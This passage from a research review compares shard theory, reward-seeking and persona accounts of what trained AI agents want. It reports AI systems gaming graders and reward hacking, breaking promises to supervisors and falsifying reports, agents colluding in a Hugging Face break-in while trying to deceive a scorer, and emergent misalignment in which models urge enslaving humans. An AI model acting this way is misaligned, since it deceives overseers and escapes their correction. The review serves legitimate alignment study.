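This makes the vector weak evidence for separate goals. An agent that wanted only cheese and couldn't see any would have good reason to go to the top right, where the cheese had always been. The mouse's ordinary behavior is better evidence, since the mouse often goes to the corner even when it can see the cheese.

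The team designed a second vector to attract the mouse to the top-right corner. Adding it worked, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse avoid the corner. The team was surprised that adding this vector and subtracting the cheese vector in the same run produced both effects. This is consistent with two partly separate mechanisms, though the failed subtraction suggests that neither vector simply turns a goal up or down.

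The layer that the team edited has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that roughly maps the maze. In 11 of them, positive values followed the cheese when the team moved it. To check what these channels do, Mini and colleagues replaced their values with ones recorded in other mazes. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most likely move at a decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly, but not only, the cheese's location.

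Turner guessed that moving the positive values would move the mouse, but he did not record this prediction before testing it. Setting a single value in channel 55 to +5.5 often made the mouse ignore the real cheese and go to the corresponding square. This edit worked best for squares near the path to the top right and failed for some others. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

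The retargeting shows that the network stores a destination separately from its ability to navigate. This is useful for controlling the network, but it isn't evidence for shards over a maximizer, because a program that searched for the shortest route to the cheese would also store the cheese's location, and changing the stored location would redirect it too.

The maze work led to a successful forecast about language models. Turner recorded a 60% probability that similar edits could change the values of language models without retraining, lowered it to 35% when some other vectors failed in the maze, and then raised it to 65%. As Mini and colleagues note, researchers have since steered language models by adding vectors to their activations. However, the forecast was about an editing technique, and someone could have made it without believing in shards.

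### Where cheese-seeking switches on

A later study of the same network, done as a project for an AI safety course, removed all the walls. In an empty 15-by-15 maze without cheese, the mouse preferred the top right only when it was near an edge or corner, and had no clear preferred direction in the middle. Adding cheese changed the mouse's preferred moves nearby but had little effect farther away. Its effect on the network's later layers also faded once the mouse was about four diagonal squares away.

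Probes on almost every layer could detect whether the maze contained cheese, wherever the mouse was, and the probe on the layer that selects the move was still right 90% of the time. This contradicted the study's prediction that the later layers would not retain information about distant cheese. A probe on the layer where the earlier team had found its 11 channels could also accurately estimate the distance between mouse and cheese. The network therefore encodes the presence of distant cheese but doesn't act on that information.

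This result fits contextual activation, but a discounting agent with two goals would behave the same way, because faraway cheese is worth less to it. Without walls, the straight-line distance and the number of steps are nearly the same, so this experiment can't show which one the network uses. The training mazes always had walls, so the network had not been trained on mazes like these.

### Would a stronger agent be a maximizer?

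One reader of the second analysis thought the network was too weak to show how capable agents decide. He expected that, as performance improved, describing the agent as a cheese-finder would become simpler and more accurate than shard theory. He suggested DreamerV3 as a stronger agent, which learns a model of its environment and uses it to train a policy. He gave a 50% chance that DreamerV3, trained on the same mazes, would reach the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes, and a 20% chance that it would do so in more than 99%.

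Turner replied that a result above 90% would somewhat surprise him and one above 99% would surprise him a lot. He didn't think the network was weak, because a version with a quarter of the channels in each layer also learned to reach the cheese every time in training. Even a network trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 15×15 squares sometimes went to the corner. He agreed that scattering the training cheese over 25 random squares would probably produce something closer to a pure cheese-seeker.

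The exchange ended without anyone running the experiment, and the bet would not have settled the disagreement. During training, an agent that always seeks the top-right area and then looks for cheese there earns as much reward as one that seeks cheese everywhere, so a more capable learner could become a perfect maximizer of a corner goal and reach the cheese less often. A better test would measure whether a stronger agent's choices depend only on path lengths and whether it keeps the same priorities as it moves through a maze.

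Turner also thought that an agent made of shards could plan by predicting consequences, as long as it wasn't searching for the best way to achieve one objective that is the same in every situation. He doubted that a deep convolutional network could easily learn a search procedure. The Sokoban network in which Taufeeque and colleagues found stored plans is recurrent (it carries information from one step to the next), so architecture may well affect which description fits. That would weaken claim 6, that architecture matters little.

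### What 298 training histories reveal

Better evidence on claims 6 and 7 comes from an experiment that doesn't use the language of shards. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 maze agents to reach an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained most of the agents on a different target in a second stage. Finally, they tested each agent on every pair of 24 objects, in 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

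Their model gives each feature a value and adds up the values of an object's features. Training on a target raises the values of its features until the total reaches a fixed level $T$. In the simplest case, where all features are equally easy to learn and don't affect one another, the update is

$$w' = w + \frac{T - \phi \cdot w}{\|\phi\|^2}\,\phi$$

where $w$ lists the feature values and $\phi$ has a 1 for each feature of the target and a 0 for every other feature. Suppose $T$ is 4 and all values start at 0. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. A black cross is then already worth 2, so a second stage with that target adds only 1 to each of its features, for a final result of cross 3, red 2 and black 1. An agent trained only on the black cross would value cross and black at 2 each.

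The example reproduces the main patterns in the data. A value from the first stage persists even when the second stage no longer rewards it (red), a repeated feature grows stronger (cross), and an existing value holds back a new one (black). The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the preferences of agents with two. This supports claim 7 more directly than any result from the cheese maze, though only for simple objects in small mazes.

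The results support claim 6 less well. A version of the model that used only the last stage did worse, so earlier training matters. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full one. Brown and Young used only one type of network, and attribute its tendency to generalize more by shape than by color to known biases of convolutional networks. If they are right, architecture affects what an agent comes to value. Chan had a similar doubt about claim 6, based on small networks that learn a form of arithmetic. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, solved it with three to five basic patterns, while a simpler network used up to 50. Even transformers with the same training data learned different patterns when they started from different random weights, which made him doubt claim 7 too.

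Brown and Young also found that one fixed score per object correctly predicted, for 89.7% of held-out pairs, which of the two objects an agent would reach more often. That looks more like a stable set of values than a bundle of impulses. But they averaged each comparison over 100 mazes with the objects in different places, which would hide any distance effects like those in the cheese maze.

### Do strategic shards take over?

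Claim 5 would bring shard theory closer to the maximizer view. Some shards may be little more than reflexes, while others pursue a goal strategically in many situations. For example, a person's shard for staying healthy might steer them away from a candy store. The candy shard then never activates or receives more reward, while the health shard keeps growing. Over time, the strategic shards would control more and more of the agent's behavior.

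Chan illustrated this with a toy model in which each shard has a strength, and a softmax over the strengths gives the probability that the agent follows it. If two shards start with equal strength and only the strategic one gains 1 each round, the probability of following the other falls from 50% to about 5% after three rounds. He expected agents to become more coherent as they learn, but didn't know whether this would happen through shards competing or merging. Another reader asked why any of the weaker shards should survive. One reply was that the planning system is itself made of shards, so a more coherent agent would still have them.

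The toy model leaves out context, which is central to shard theory. A shard that never activates doesn't weaken just because others get stronger, so the candy shard could be as strong as ever the next time the person walks into the store. Training might still weaken it, for example through a penalty on large weights. But the agents in Brown and Young's experiment still valued features from their first stage after 3 million steps of training towards another target, so unrewarded values can last a long time. If the same is true of larger agents, one that has consistently pursued a single goal through months of use could still act on an old impulse when a situation activates it.

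## Whether agents pursue reward

According to shard theory, the reward function is a poor model of what an agent ends up pursuing. Many writers on AI risk have instead expected that a capable enough agent will come to pursue reward itself. The two views mostly predict the same behavior during training, because doing the task is usually the way to earn the reward. Their predictions differ when an agent can get the reward without doing the task, or do the task without getting the reward.

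### The case for each view

*What goals will AIs have?* lists hypotheses about a future AI agent. One is that the agent ends up with the goal of scoring highly, simply because training keeps pushing it towards a higher score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) makes a more specific argument that working out what the grader rewards helps with many different training tasks, so continued training should make models more likely to discover this strategy and rely on it.

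In "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022), Turner argued that agents trained by reinforcement learning will not mainly value reward. His reason is that reward only strengthens the computations that led to it, which is also the mechanism behind shard theory. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. If the robot later learns what the button does, it still has no motive to press the button, because training strengthened only its thoughts about trash. It even has a reason not to, since pressing the button would reinforce button-pressing rather than putting trash away.

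Turner also answered two shorter arguments for reward-seeking. The first is that developers select agents for high reward and will therefore get agents that want it. Turner replied that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people try to have as many children as they can. The second argument relies on theorems showing that certain learning algorithms converge on the policy with the most reward. Those theorems assume far more exploration than a real agent would do, since an agent can avoid experiences that would change what it wants, as when a person who foresees becoming addicted to a drug never tries it.

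### One action and one reward

The policy-gradient update, which is the basis of most reinforcement learning for language models, shows what reward does to a network. Suppose an agent in situation $s$ takes action $a$ and gets reward $R$. The algorithm changes the network's weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability the policy gives to the action, $\eta$ sets the step size, and the gradient is the direction of weight change that raises the log of that probability fastest. A positive reward makes the action more probable, and a reward of zero changes nothing. In practice, algorithms often replace $R$ with a measure of how well the attempt did compared with others.

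Reward enters the update formula only as a multiplier. The network doesn't receive it as an input, and the formula doesn't require the network to represent it. This supports Turner's view, but the update also strengthens whatever helped produce the action, which can include thoughts about the grader.

A toy agent with two weights shows how much this matters. It chooses between a proper fix and special-casing a test, and scores each action as

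$$\text{score}(a) = w_u\,u(a) + w_g\,g(a)$$

where $u(a)$ is 1 if the agent has noticed that the user wants the action, $g(a)$ is 1 if it has noticed that the grader rewards the action, and both are otherwise 0. The weights start at 0, so a softmax gives each action a 50% chance. In training, the user wants the fix and the grader rewards it. The agent picks the fix and gets a reward of 1. With $\eta = 1$, each weight rises by $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, and the probability of the fix rises to 73%. If a second agent never thinks about the grader, only $w_u$ rises, and its probability of the fix goes to 62%.

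Now both agents learn that the grader will reward only special-casing, while the user still wants the fix. The first agent scores each action 0.5 and chooses at random. The second still picks the fix 62% of the time. Both had taken the same action for the same reward, so we can't tell from the update alone whether training produces reward-seekers. That depends on which considerations were active when the agent was rewarded.

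In 2022 Turner expected agents to form other values before they knew anything about reward. He has since withdrawn that argument for language models, because they learn about reward in pretraining, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the first step, as it can any other thoughts. He still predicts that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a "reward optimizer", an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. A contributor to the online discussion *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* thinks that current language models don't treat reward as their target, but that more intelligent ones that reflect on their goals probably will.

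### Same rewards, different reasons

If Turner is right, two training runs that reward the same behavior can produce different agents when the reasons for that behavior differ. Researchers have tested this with reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how it is graded, for example by writing code that works only on the test cases.

In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) had a model solve coding problems under a prompt that encouraged cheating. They then removed the prompt and trained the model only on responses that ended in an honest solution. The model still became more inclined to cheat, even on new problems of the same kind.

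The training set had only 146 examples, and the researchers checked many of them by hand. They removed two or three cheating solutions that their automated judge had missed, so leftover cheating probably doesn't explain the result. The more likely cause is the reasoning the model wrote before its answers. Half of these passages mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong. Most were not very suspicious, and when one researcher sampled ten, seven looked innocent. Either a minority of suspicious passages was enough to produce the result, or the text contained some subtler trace of the original prompt.

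One reader suggested that the reasoning could outweigh the honest answers because a model may start with firmer tendencies in its final answers than in its reasoning. Training would then mostly change the reasoning, and later answers would follow from it.

Turner called the result a win for his view of reward and said the view had helped him predict and encourage this line of research. Others replied that researchers had discussed agents that earn high reward for the wrong reasons well before 2022, and that earlier experiments had also produced bad behavior from perfectly labeled data. A defender of Turner answered that in the older stories the wrong goal helps the agent earn reward, while in this result thinking about cheating earned no reward and the model learned it as a reflex.

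Turner himself says the prediction was not precise. He had wondered whether a model could learn to reward hack from perfect feedback, and had encouraged others to study how reasoning and prompts affect reinforcement learning. Suggesting a fruitful experiment makes a theory useful, but it is weaker evidence for the theory than predicting the result in advance.

The experiment also varied what the model wrote, while Turner's theory is about the computations inside it. An update makes the written words more probable through whatever internal change is easiest, which may not strengthen the computation that first produced them. In this experiment, the updates probably strengthened a different computation, because the prompt that encouraged cheating was absent during training. So the result is good evidence that written reasoning affects how a model generalizes, but only indirect evidence about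 the model's internal reasons.

Inoculation prompting tells a model during training that it may take a shortcut, which changes what the behavior means without removing it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways, such as cooperating with malicious users and attempting sabotage. Adding one line to the training prompt that presented cheating as acceptable reduced this wider misbehavior by 75–90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. Reward for cheating can't by itself explain the wider misbehavior, because the model earned that reward with or without the added line.

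Højmark and colleagues describe the method as a partial remedy and cite a later study in which models still generalized badly. Azarbal also helped develop a related method, which takes answers written under prompts that discourage misbehavior and trains the model to give them under more permissive prompts.

These experiments support Turner's claim that reasons matter, but they are at most weak evidence against reward-seeking, because the reasons that training strengthens could include the wish to satisfy a grader, as the toy agent illustrates.

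### Models that reason about their graders

Some models do reason this way without special prompting. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two of these checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. In one example, which the researchers say they cherry-picked, a user asked for a random odd number, the metadata showed a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

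Turner warns that a model's reasoning about reward is ambiguous. A model that writes about getting a higher reward may just mean doing well, may be repeating what it has read about AI, or may be pursuing reward as a means to something else. Models can also take a grader into account without writing about it. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

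Suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of a grader lowered the reward the model earned in training. According to Anthropic's fuller description, quoted in a comment on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* (a post about the o3 study), suppression mostly reduced habits of style and presentation that graders encouraged, and the representation was less active in deployment than in training. This is evidence that the representation influenced the model's behavior, though fairly superficially.

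To measure the influence more directly, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader by training copies of the model on thousands of made-up articles, memos and other documents. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would not work well, because a capable model may recognize a test and do what it thinks the testers want. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described only what each authority wanted, not how AI models behave, so that a copy could not imitate behavior it had read about.

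Each copy then did a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could complete the task by breaking that promise. With a late checkpoint, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. With an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

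The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task changed little. Most of the effect came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. This suggests that the late checkpoint had already been acting as if the grader rewarded only completion.

A later checkpoint might simply absorb documents better. To check this, the researchers used documents that paired different authorities with conflicting but harmless coding styles, such as single or double quotes. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models' preference for the grader's style over that of users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law grew during training. Preferences between two of these other authorities changed much less.

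Training on reward hacking also increased the effect, but by very different amounts. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

Højmark and colleagues had predicted that honesty would depend more on beliefs about the grader in the late checkpoint than in the early one. The result therefore supports the reward-seeking view, at least for models without safety training. Turner's view did not predict the result, but is compatible with it now that he accepts that language models know about reward from the start.

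### Motives in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for the evaluator METR and the research group Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way.

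The investigators had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as seeking information about the automated scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts. It labeled understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents, and finding solutions or records as the main motive for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely.

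The agents had already found a way to produce answers that would have earned a perfect score, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. This belief led to days of work, as many of them looked for ways to make the cheating look legitimate.

These agents did some things that an agent wanting only its own reward would not have done. The labels for 21 of the 100 included helping other agents. Some ended their own runs or risked failing their tasks to learn something about the scorer that only others could use. Several of these believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose, but many agents also shared discoveries that brought them no benefit.

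A mixture of motives explains the incident better than a single drive for reward does. The investigation did not cover the agents' training, so it can't show how those motives arose.

### Which motives survive training

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) treats reward-seeking as one of several motives that could remain after training. A motive gains influence over an agent if it leads to behavior that training reinforces. To predict which motives will last, the paper considers what an agent with each motive would do in training and how much reward it would earn.

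Take a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. Mallen and Shlegeris find three kinds of motive that could earn the maximum:

- Wanting reward itself, or something closely tied to it, such as having influence after deployment.
- Wanting something that the agent can get only if it survives training, such as power in the long run. They call such an agent a schemer, and it earns reward as a means to its goal.
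- A patchwork of narrower motives, such as one for passing tests and one for pleasing the reward model, which together produce all the rewarded behavior.

If some of the tests are wrong, an agent that wants only what the developers intended will earn less than any of these.

The patchwork resembles a collection of shards. Mallen and Shlegeris doubt that it would stay very fragmented, because the agent would lack a suitable habit for each new kind of task. If it knew which actions would earn reward, training would then strengthen more general motives. But developers may use only a handful of kinds of reward, in which case a small patchwork would be enough.

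Training won't always produce the motive that earns the most reward, since some motives are more likely than others before reinforcement learning begins. Suppose the odds of reward-seeking against following instructions start at 1 to 99, and training multiplies them by 50 because reward-seeking earns more. The odds end at 50 to 99, so the probability of reward-seeking is about 34%. Many current models also seem to finish training without trying some forms of cheating that would have earned more reward, so they stay closer to their pretrained behavior.

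Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that a collection of narrow motives, like a utility function over whole histories, can fit any behavior, so a theorist must first specify what earns reward and which motives were likely beforehand. They also expect their model to help little if the order of events in training matters a lot. For example, an agent penalized early in training for a crude cheat might never try a subtler one that would have earned reward. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that the model leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motives.

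### Observations that would separate the views

Turner has described a result that would count against his view. Given a clear choice between getting more reward and completing the task, a system trained by reinforcement learning would have to choose the reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks. The behavior would have to arise from ordinary training, and the system would have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by deceiving the process that assigns it. Finding an unintended way to complete the task would not count. As evidence for his view, he cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually led a model towards tampering with its reward. The model changed its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

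Neither of the 2026 findings clearly meets these conditions. The o3 checkpoint sided with the grader against its developers, but it did so by completing the task and did not tamper with the grading process. The Hugging Face agents did try to deceive a scorer, but those given impossible tasks did not have the option of completing the task without reward, and OpenAI withheld some details of how the main model was trained.

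Turner has also made a prediction about what would cause a model to optimize for reward, which researchers could test if such a model appears. They could repeat the training with a model that has never read about reinforcement learning or misbehaving AI. If the new model doesn't seek reward, the original probably learned to do so from text about AI. If it does, reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking without such text.

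A more direct test would give two copies of a model the same tasks and rewards, but remove from one copy's training every attempt in which the model reasons about a grader. Researchers could then use made-up documents, as Højmark and colleagues did, to measure how much each copy's behavior depends on its beliefs about the grader. Turner's view predicts that this dependence will grow much less in the filtered copy. If it grows equally in both, reward-seeking can develop without such reasoning. The filter would also have to detect reasoning the model doesn't write down, which current methods do only imperfectly.

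Mallen and Shlegeris discuss "honest tests", in which developers credibly promise a high reward for a harmful or unproductive action. A reward-seeker takes the offer, even if it knows the developers will then try to train the tendency away. An agent that wants to keep its influence refuses, and so does one that wants what the developers want, so refusal doesn't show which kind of agent it is.

A flawed reward may change an agent's beliefs rather than its motives. An agent that keeps losing reward for refusing to hard-code answers may conclude that the developers want hard-coding. Such an agent should stop once the developers convince it otherwise, while a reward-seeker should continue as long as hard-coding earns reward.

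## Predictive processing and the persona account

In predictive processing, a theory of the brain associated mainly with the philosopher Andy Clark and the neuroscientist Karl Friston, even wanting something is a kind of prediction. Some researchers apply the theory to language models, which learn by predicting text. Under the more limited persona account, a language model predicts what a particular character would say and do, and post-training determines which character. The two claims are easy to confuse but need different evidence.

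### From perception to action

Predictive processing is the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the mismatch, or prediction error, to correct its beliefs. The brain can also remove a mismatch by acting to change that input. For example, a person who predicts the feel of a glass in an empty hand can drop the prediction or pick up the glass. Active inference is the theory that action works this way, so that perception and action both reduce the same quantity, variational free energy.

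Suppose an agent observes $o$ and assigns a probability $q(s)$ to each hidden state $s$ that might have caused it. Its model of the world gives the joint probability $p(s,o)$. The free energy is

$$F = \sum_s q(s)\ln\frac{q(s)}{p(s,o)} = \mathrm{KL}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)\big] - \ln p(o)$$

The last term, $-\ln p(o)$, is the surprise, which is larger for observations that are less probable under the model. The KL divergence measures how far the agent's beliefs are from the ones Bayes' rule would give. It is never negative, so free energy is an upper bound on surprise. The agent uses this bound because calculating the surprise exactly usually takes too much computation.

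For example, the coding agent thinks that a failed test is equally likely to come from a bug in the code or from an outdated test. It then sees an error message that appears 80% of the time when the code has a bug and 20% of the time when the test is outdated. The message had a 50% chance overall, so the surprise is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the agent keeps its even odds, its free energy is 0.92. If it raises the probability of a bug to 80%, as Bayes' rule requires, the free energy falls to 0.69, the lowest value any belief can give. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) lists two other ways to reduce free energy: learning, which changes the model itself, and action, which changes what the agent observes.

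### Looking or acting

To plan, the agent has to score actions whose results it hasn't seen yet. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026), which applies active inference to conversations with users, derives the score by averaging over the observations the agent expects and replacing the probability of each one with a measure of how much the agent prefers it. The result is the expected free energy of action $a$:

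$$G(a) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big[q(s\mid o,a)\,\|\,q(s\mid a)\big]\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{o}\big[\ln p_{\text{pref}}(o)\big]$$

The first, information-seeking term measures how much the agent expects its beliefs to change. The second is the preference term, in which $p_{\text{pref}}(o)$ is high for outcomes the agent prefers. The agent picks the action with the lowest $G$.

Suppose the coding agent is back at even odds between a bug and an outdated test. It can look by reading the test's history, which will reveal the cause, or act by special-casing the test, which makes the test pass whatever the cause and so reveals nothing. Its preference distribution gives 0.2 to reading a history, 0.3 to a special-cased pass and the rest to other outcomes. Acting scores $-\ln 0.3 \approx 1.20$. Looking has a preference term of $-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.61$ but should yield 0.69 nats of information,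 which brings its score down to 0.92. This is the lower score, so the agent looks. If the agent were already 95% sure of the cause, looking would yield only 0.20 nats and score 1.41, so the agent would act. With these preferences, it stops looking once it is about 86% sure.

An expected utility maximizer may also look first, but only if the information could improve a later choice. $G$ also assigns value to information the agent will never use, so the two models make different predictions about useless information.

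### Goals that are predictions

In this scheme, an agent has the goal of passing tests if it predicts that it will see them pass. A failed test is a prediction error. The agent can't remove this error by expecting failure, because its preference distribution stays fixed, so it has to change the code. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, a 2023 post based mostly on the ideas of AI researcher Jan Kulveit, describes such "fixed priors" as beliefs that act like wants.

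*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a post from July 2026, tries to define actions and goals in these terms. An action is a belief that becomes more likely to be true when the agent holds it, such as "I grab that glass of water". A goal is a belief that the agent considers probable and that depends on its actions, such as "I will be hydrated". "The sun will rise" is not a goal because it doesn't depend on the agent's actions, nor is "I will freeze", because the agent considers it unlikely. The definition fails for long-term goals, since most future Olympic champions don't start out expecting a medal. The post suggests that they are so strongly biased towards believing they will win one that their other beliefs, such as those about diet and exercise, adjust to fit. It acknowledges that the theory doesn't yet have a full mathematical model.

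The main objection is that preferences written as expectations can fit any behavior. For any utility function $U$, a theorist can make $p_{\text{pref}}(o)$ proportional to $e^{U(o)}$, and the preference term then equals expected utility with the sign reversed, apart from a constant. Active inference therefore has the same problem as utility theory: for every policy, there is some utility function that fits it. For example, critics often ask why an animal that avoids surprise doesn't stay in a dark, quiet room. The usual answer is that animals expect to eat and explore, so the room would surprise them. But the theorist infers these expectations mainly from the fact that animals leave dark rooms.

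*Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin, Friston and colleagues, 2026) says that when an active inference agent behaves unexpectedly, the cause is a wrong belief, an unusual preference or a bad model, never the decision rule. If so, no behavior can count against the rule. The search failures of language models described earlier, such as leaving cabinets unopened, seem to count against the information-seeking term, but a defender could say that those models were so overconfident that searching offered no expected information gain. Even a clear failure of that term might not refute the wider theory, because *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) derives an agent's predictions about its future sensations without using expected free energy.

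Defenders reply that active inference is a framework for building specific theories, called process models, which can be tested. A process model fixes the agent's beliefs, preferences and way of updating before anyone sees the data. For example, the model of the coding agent above predicts that it will stop looking once it reaches 86%, so the model is wrong if the agent is still looking at 95%. *Schema-based active inference* presents a process model and relates it to how the frontal cortex encodes abstract structure. This is a good reply, but it leaves the burden of proof with whoever applies the theory to a trained agent. Wilson and colleagues demonstrate their method on agents they built themselves, in a simple maze with a cue that the agent can check before choosing an arm. Their results show how changes to beliefs and preferences change behavior in such agents, but not that a language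 model has beliefs or preferences in this form.

### The missing loop

In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argue that language models already fit most of the predictive processing scheme. In pretraining, text serves as sensory input, and the network builds a model of whatever produced it. Its outputs are actions because they appear on web pages, people carry out the plans they contain, and other software uses them. They compare the training text to overheard conversations that switch every few minutes to another speaker, place and year. A brain with only this input would find fantasy worlds as real as current events, so they are not surprised that language models make things up.

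Language models in 2023 lacked a tight loop between acting and perceiving the effects. An animal sees the result of a movement at once. The models affected the world constantly, but developers trained a new one only about once a year, and little of that effect reached the training. Kulveit and colleagues described three ways to close the loop, from loosest to tightest. A model's published text can enter its successor's training data, developers can fine-tune on conversations with users, or the model can learn continuously from its own outputs and the replies.

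*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* makes two speculative predictions about models whose outputs influence later training data. First, the models would become more self-aware, because acting is a good way to locate oneself, just as someone watching dozens of security cameras could find themselves on the screens by waving a hand. Second, they would develop a drive to change the world so that it better matches their predictions. For example, suppose a model explains a formula very clearly. Users repeat the explanation in papers and blogs, the next model trains on them, and training strengthens the computation that produced the explanation. This requires no reward and no intention on the model's part.

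Many agents now have part of such a loop. A coding agent runs a command, reads the output and chooses its next command. But reading the output doesn't change its weights, and Kulveit and colleagues counted this kind of feedback as only a minimal version of the loop. Reinforcement learning does change the weights after the agent acts, but it aims to make rewarded actions more probable rather than to improve predictions of what the environment will return. The slow loop through published text is clearly running, since models now learn about earlier chatbots in pretraining.

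Researchers have tested very little of what this loop should do. Some evidence of self-knowledge fits the first prediction. Ackerman (2026), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, used behavioral tests modeled on animal research instead of asking models about themselves, because models can repeat convincing descriptions from their training text. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs* reports that recent leading models can base decisions on how confident they are in their own knowledge, and Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, argue that models can learn about themselves by introspection. But these studies weren't designed to vary the loop, so larger networks or more text about AI could explain the results equally well. The second prediction remains essentially untested.

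A test would need two copies of one model, both trained over several rounds to predict conversations with users. One copy would train on its own conversations and the other on a different model's. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, only the first copy should increasingly steer users towards replies it can predict.

### A character learned from text

The persona account grew out of the simulator view, which a writer known as janus set out in 2022, and it includes no claim about free energy. On the simulator view, a pretrained model simulates whatever process produced its text, including many different people, without being any of them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends can have the same persona in both settings, as long as the persona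 and the situation together predict what they write.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose a theory of AI assistants. They argue that the network learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, because predicting a story requires a model of what its characters believe and want. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The network is like an author, and users mostly talk to the Assistant character. The theory predicts that training the network to give a particular answer to a prompt will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would answer that prompt that way.

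The reasoning resembles Bayes' rule. Suppose a network gives a 98% chance that the Assistant is a careful programmer and a 2% chance that it is malicious. A careful programmer adds an unrequested security hole 1% of the time, and a malicious one does so 50% of the time. One example of an unrequested security hole raises the probability of malice from 2% to about half. But if the user asked for the security hole, say for a class, both characters would provide it, so the probability stays at 2%.

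### Insecure code

This is roughly what happened in the best-known experiment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security hole, with no comment pointing it out. The model then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, and when a user said she was tired of her husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. With GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

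Three controls did not produce similar behavior: training on secure code, training the model to comply with harmful requests, and training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it. Inoculation prompting also relies on this last result. Betley and colleagues conclude that the apparent intent behind the code matters, not only its content.

The persona account explains all of this well, but only after the fact. Betley and colleagues first released the finding in February 2025, a year before Marks and colleagues published their theory, and the finding surprised even researchers in the field, according to Betley and colleagues. The Bayesian version is also too simple. With numbers like those above, a few examples would make malice nearly certain, yet after 6,000 examples the model still answered most questions acceptably. Perhaps the training also made other characters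 more likely, such as a careless programmer who means no harm.

The character isn't equally malicious everywhere, either. The model gave misaligned answers more often when the researchers asked it to answer in the form of code, like its training examples. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on number sequences full of numbers such as 666, written by a model that had been told to be evil. GPT-4o was most misaligned when questions had the same format as this training data. A malicious person would be malicious in any format, so this looks more like a response triggered by context, as in shard theory. Defenders of the persona account could say that the format is a clue about which character is speaking, but then the account would fit almost any pattern.

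Later experiments also complicate the picture:

- *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure the misalignment almost immediately, but that this was largely due to a difference in the length of the responses. Once the lengths matched, the models could go back and forth between misaligned and aligned.
- *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ markedly in which bad behaviors they showed. A single "evil" character would not explain that.
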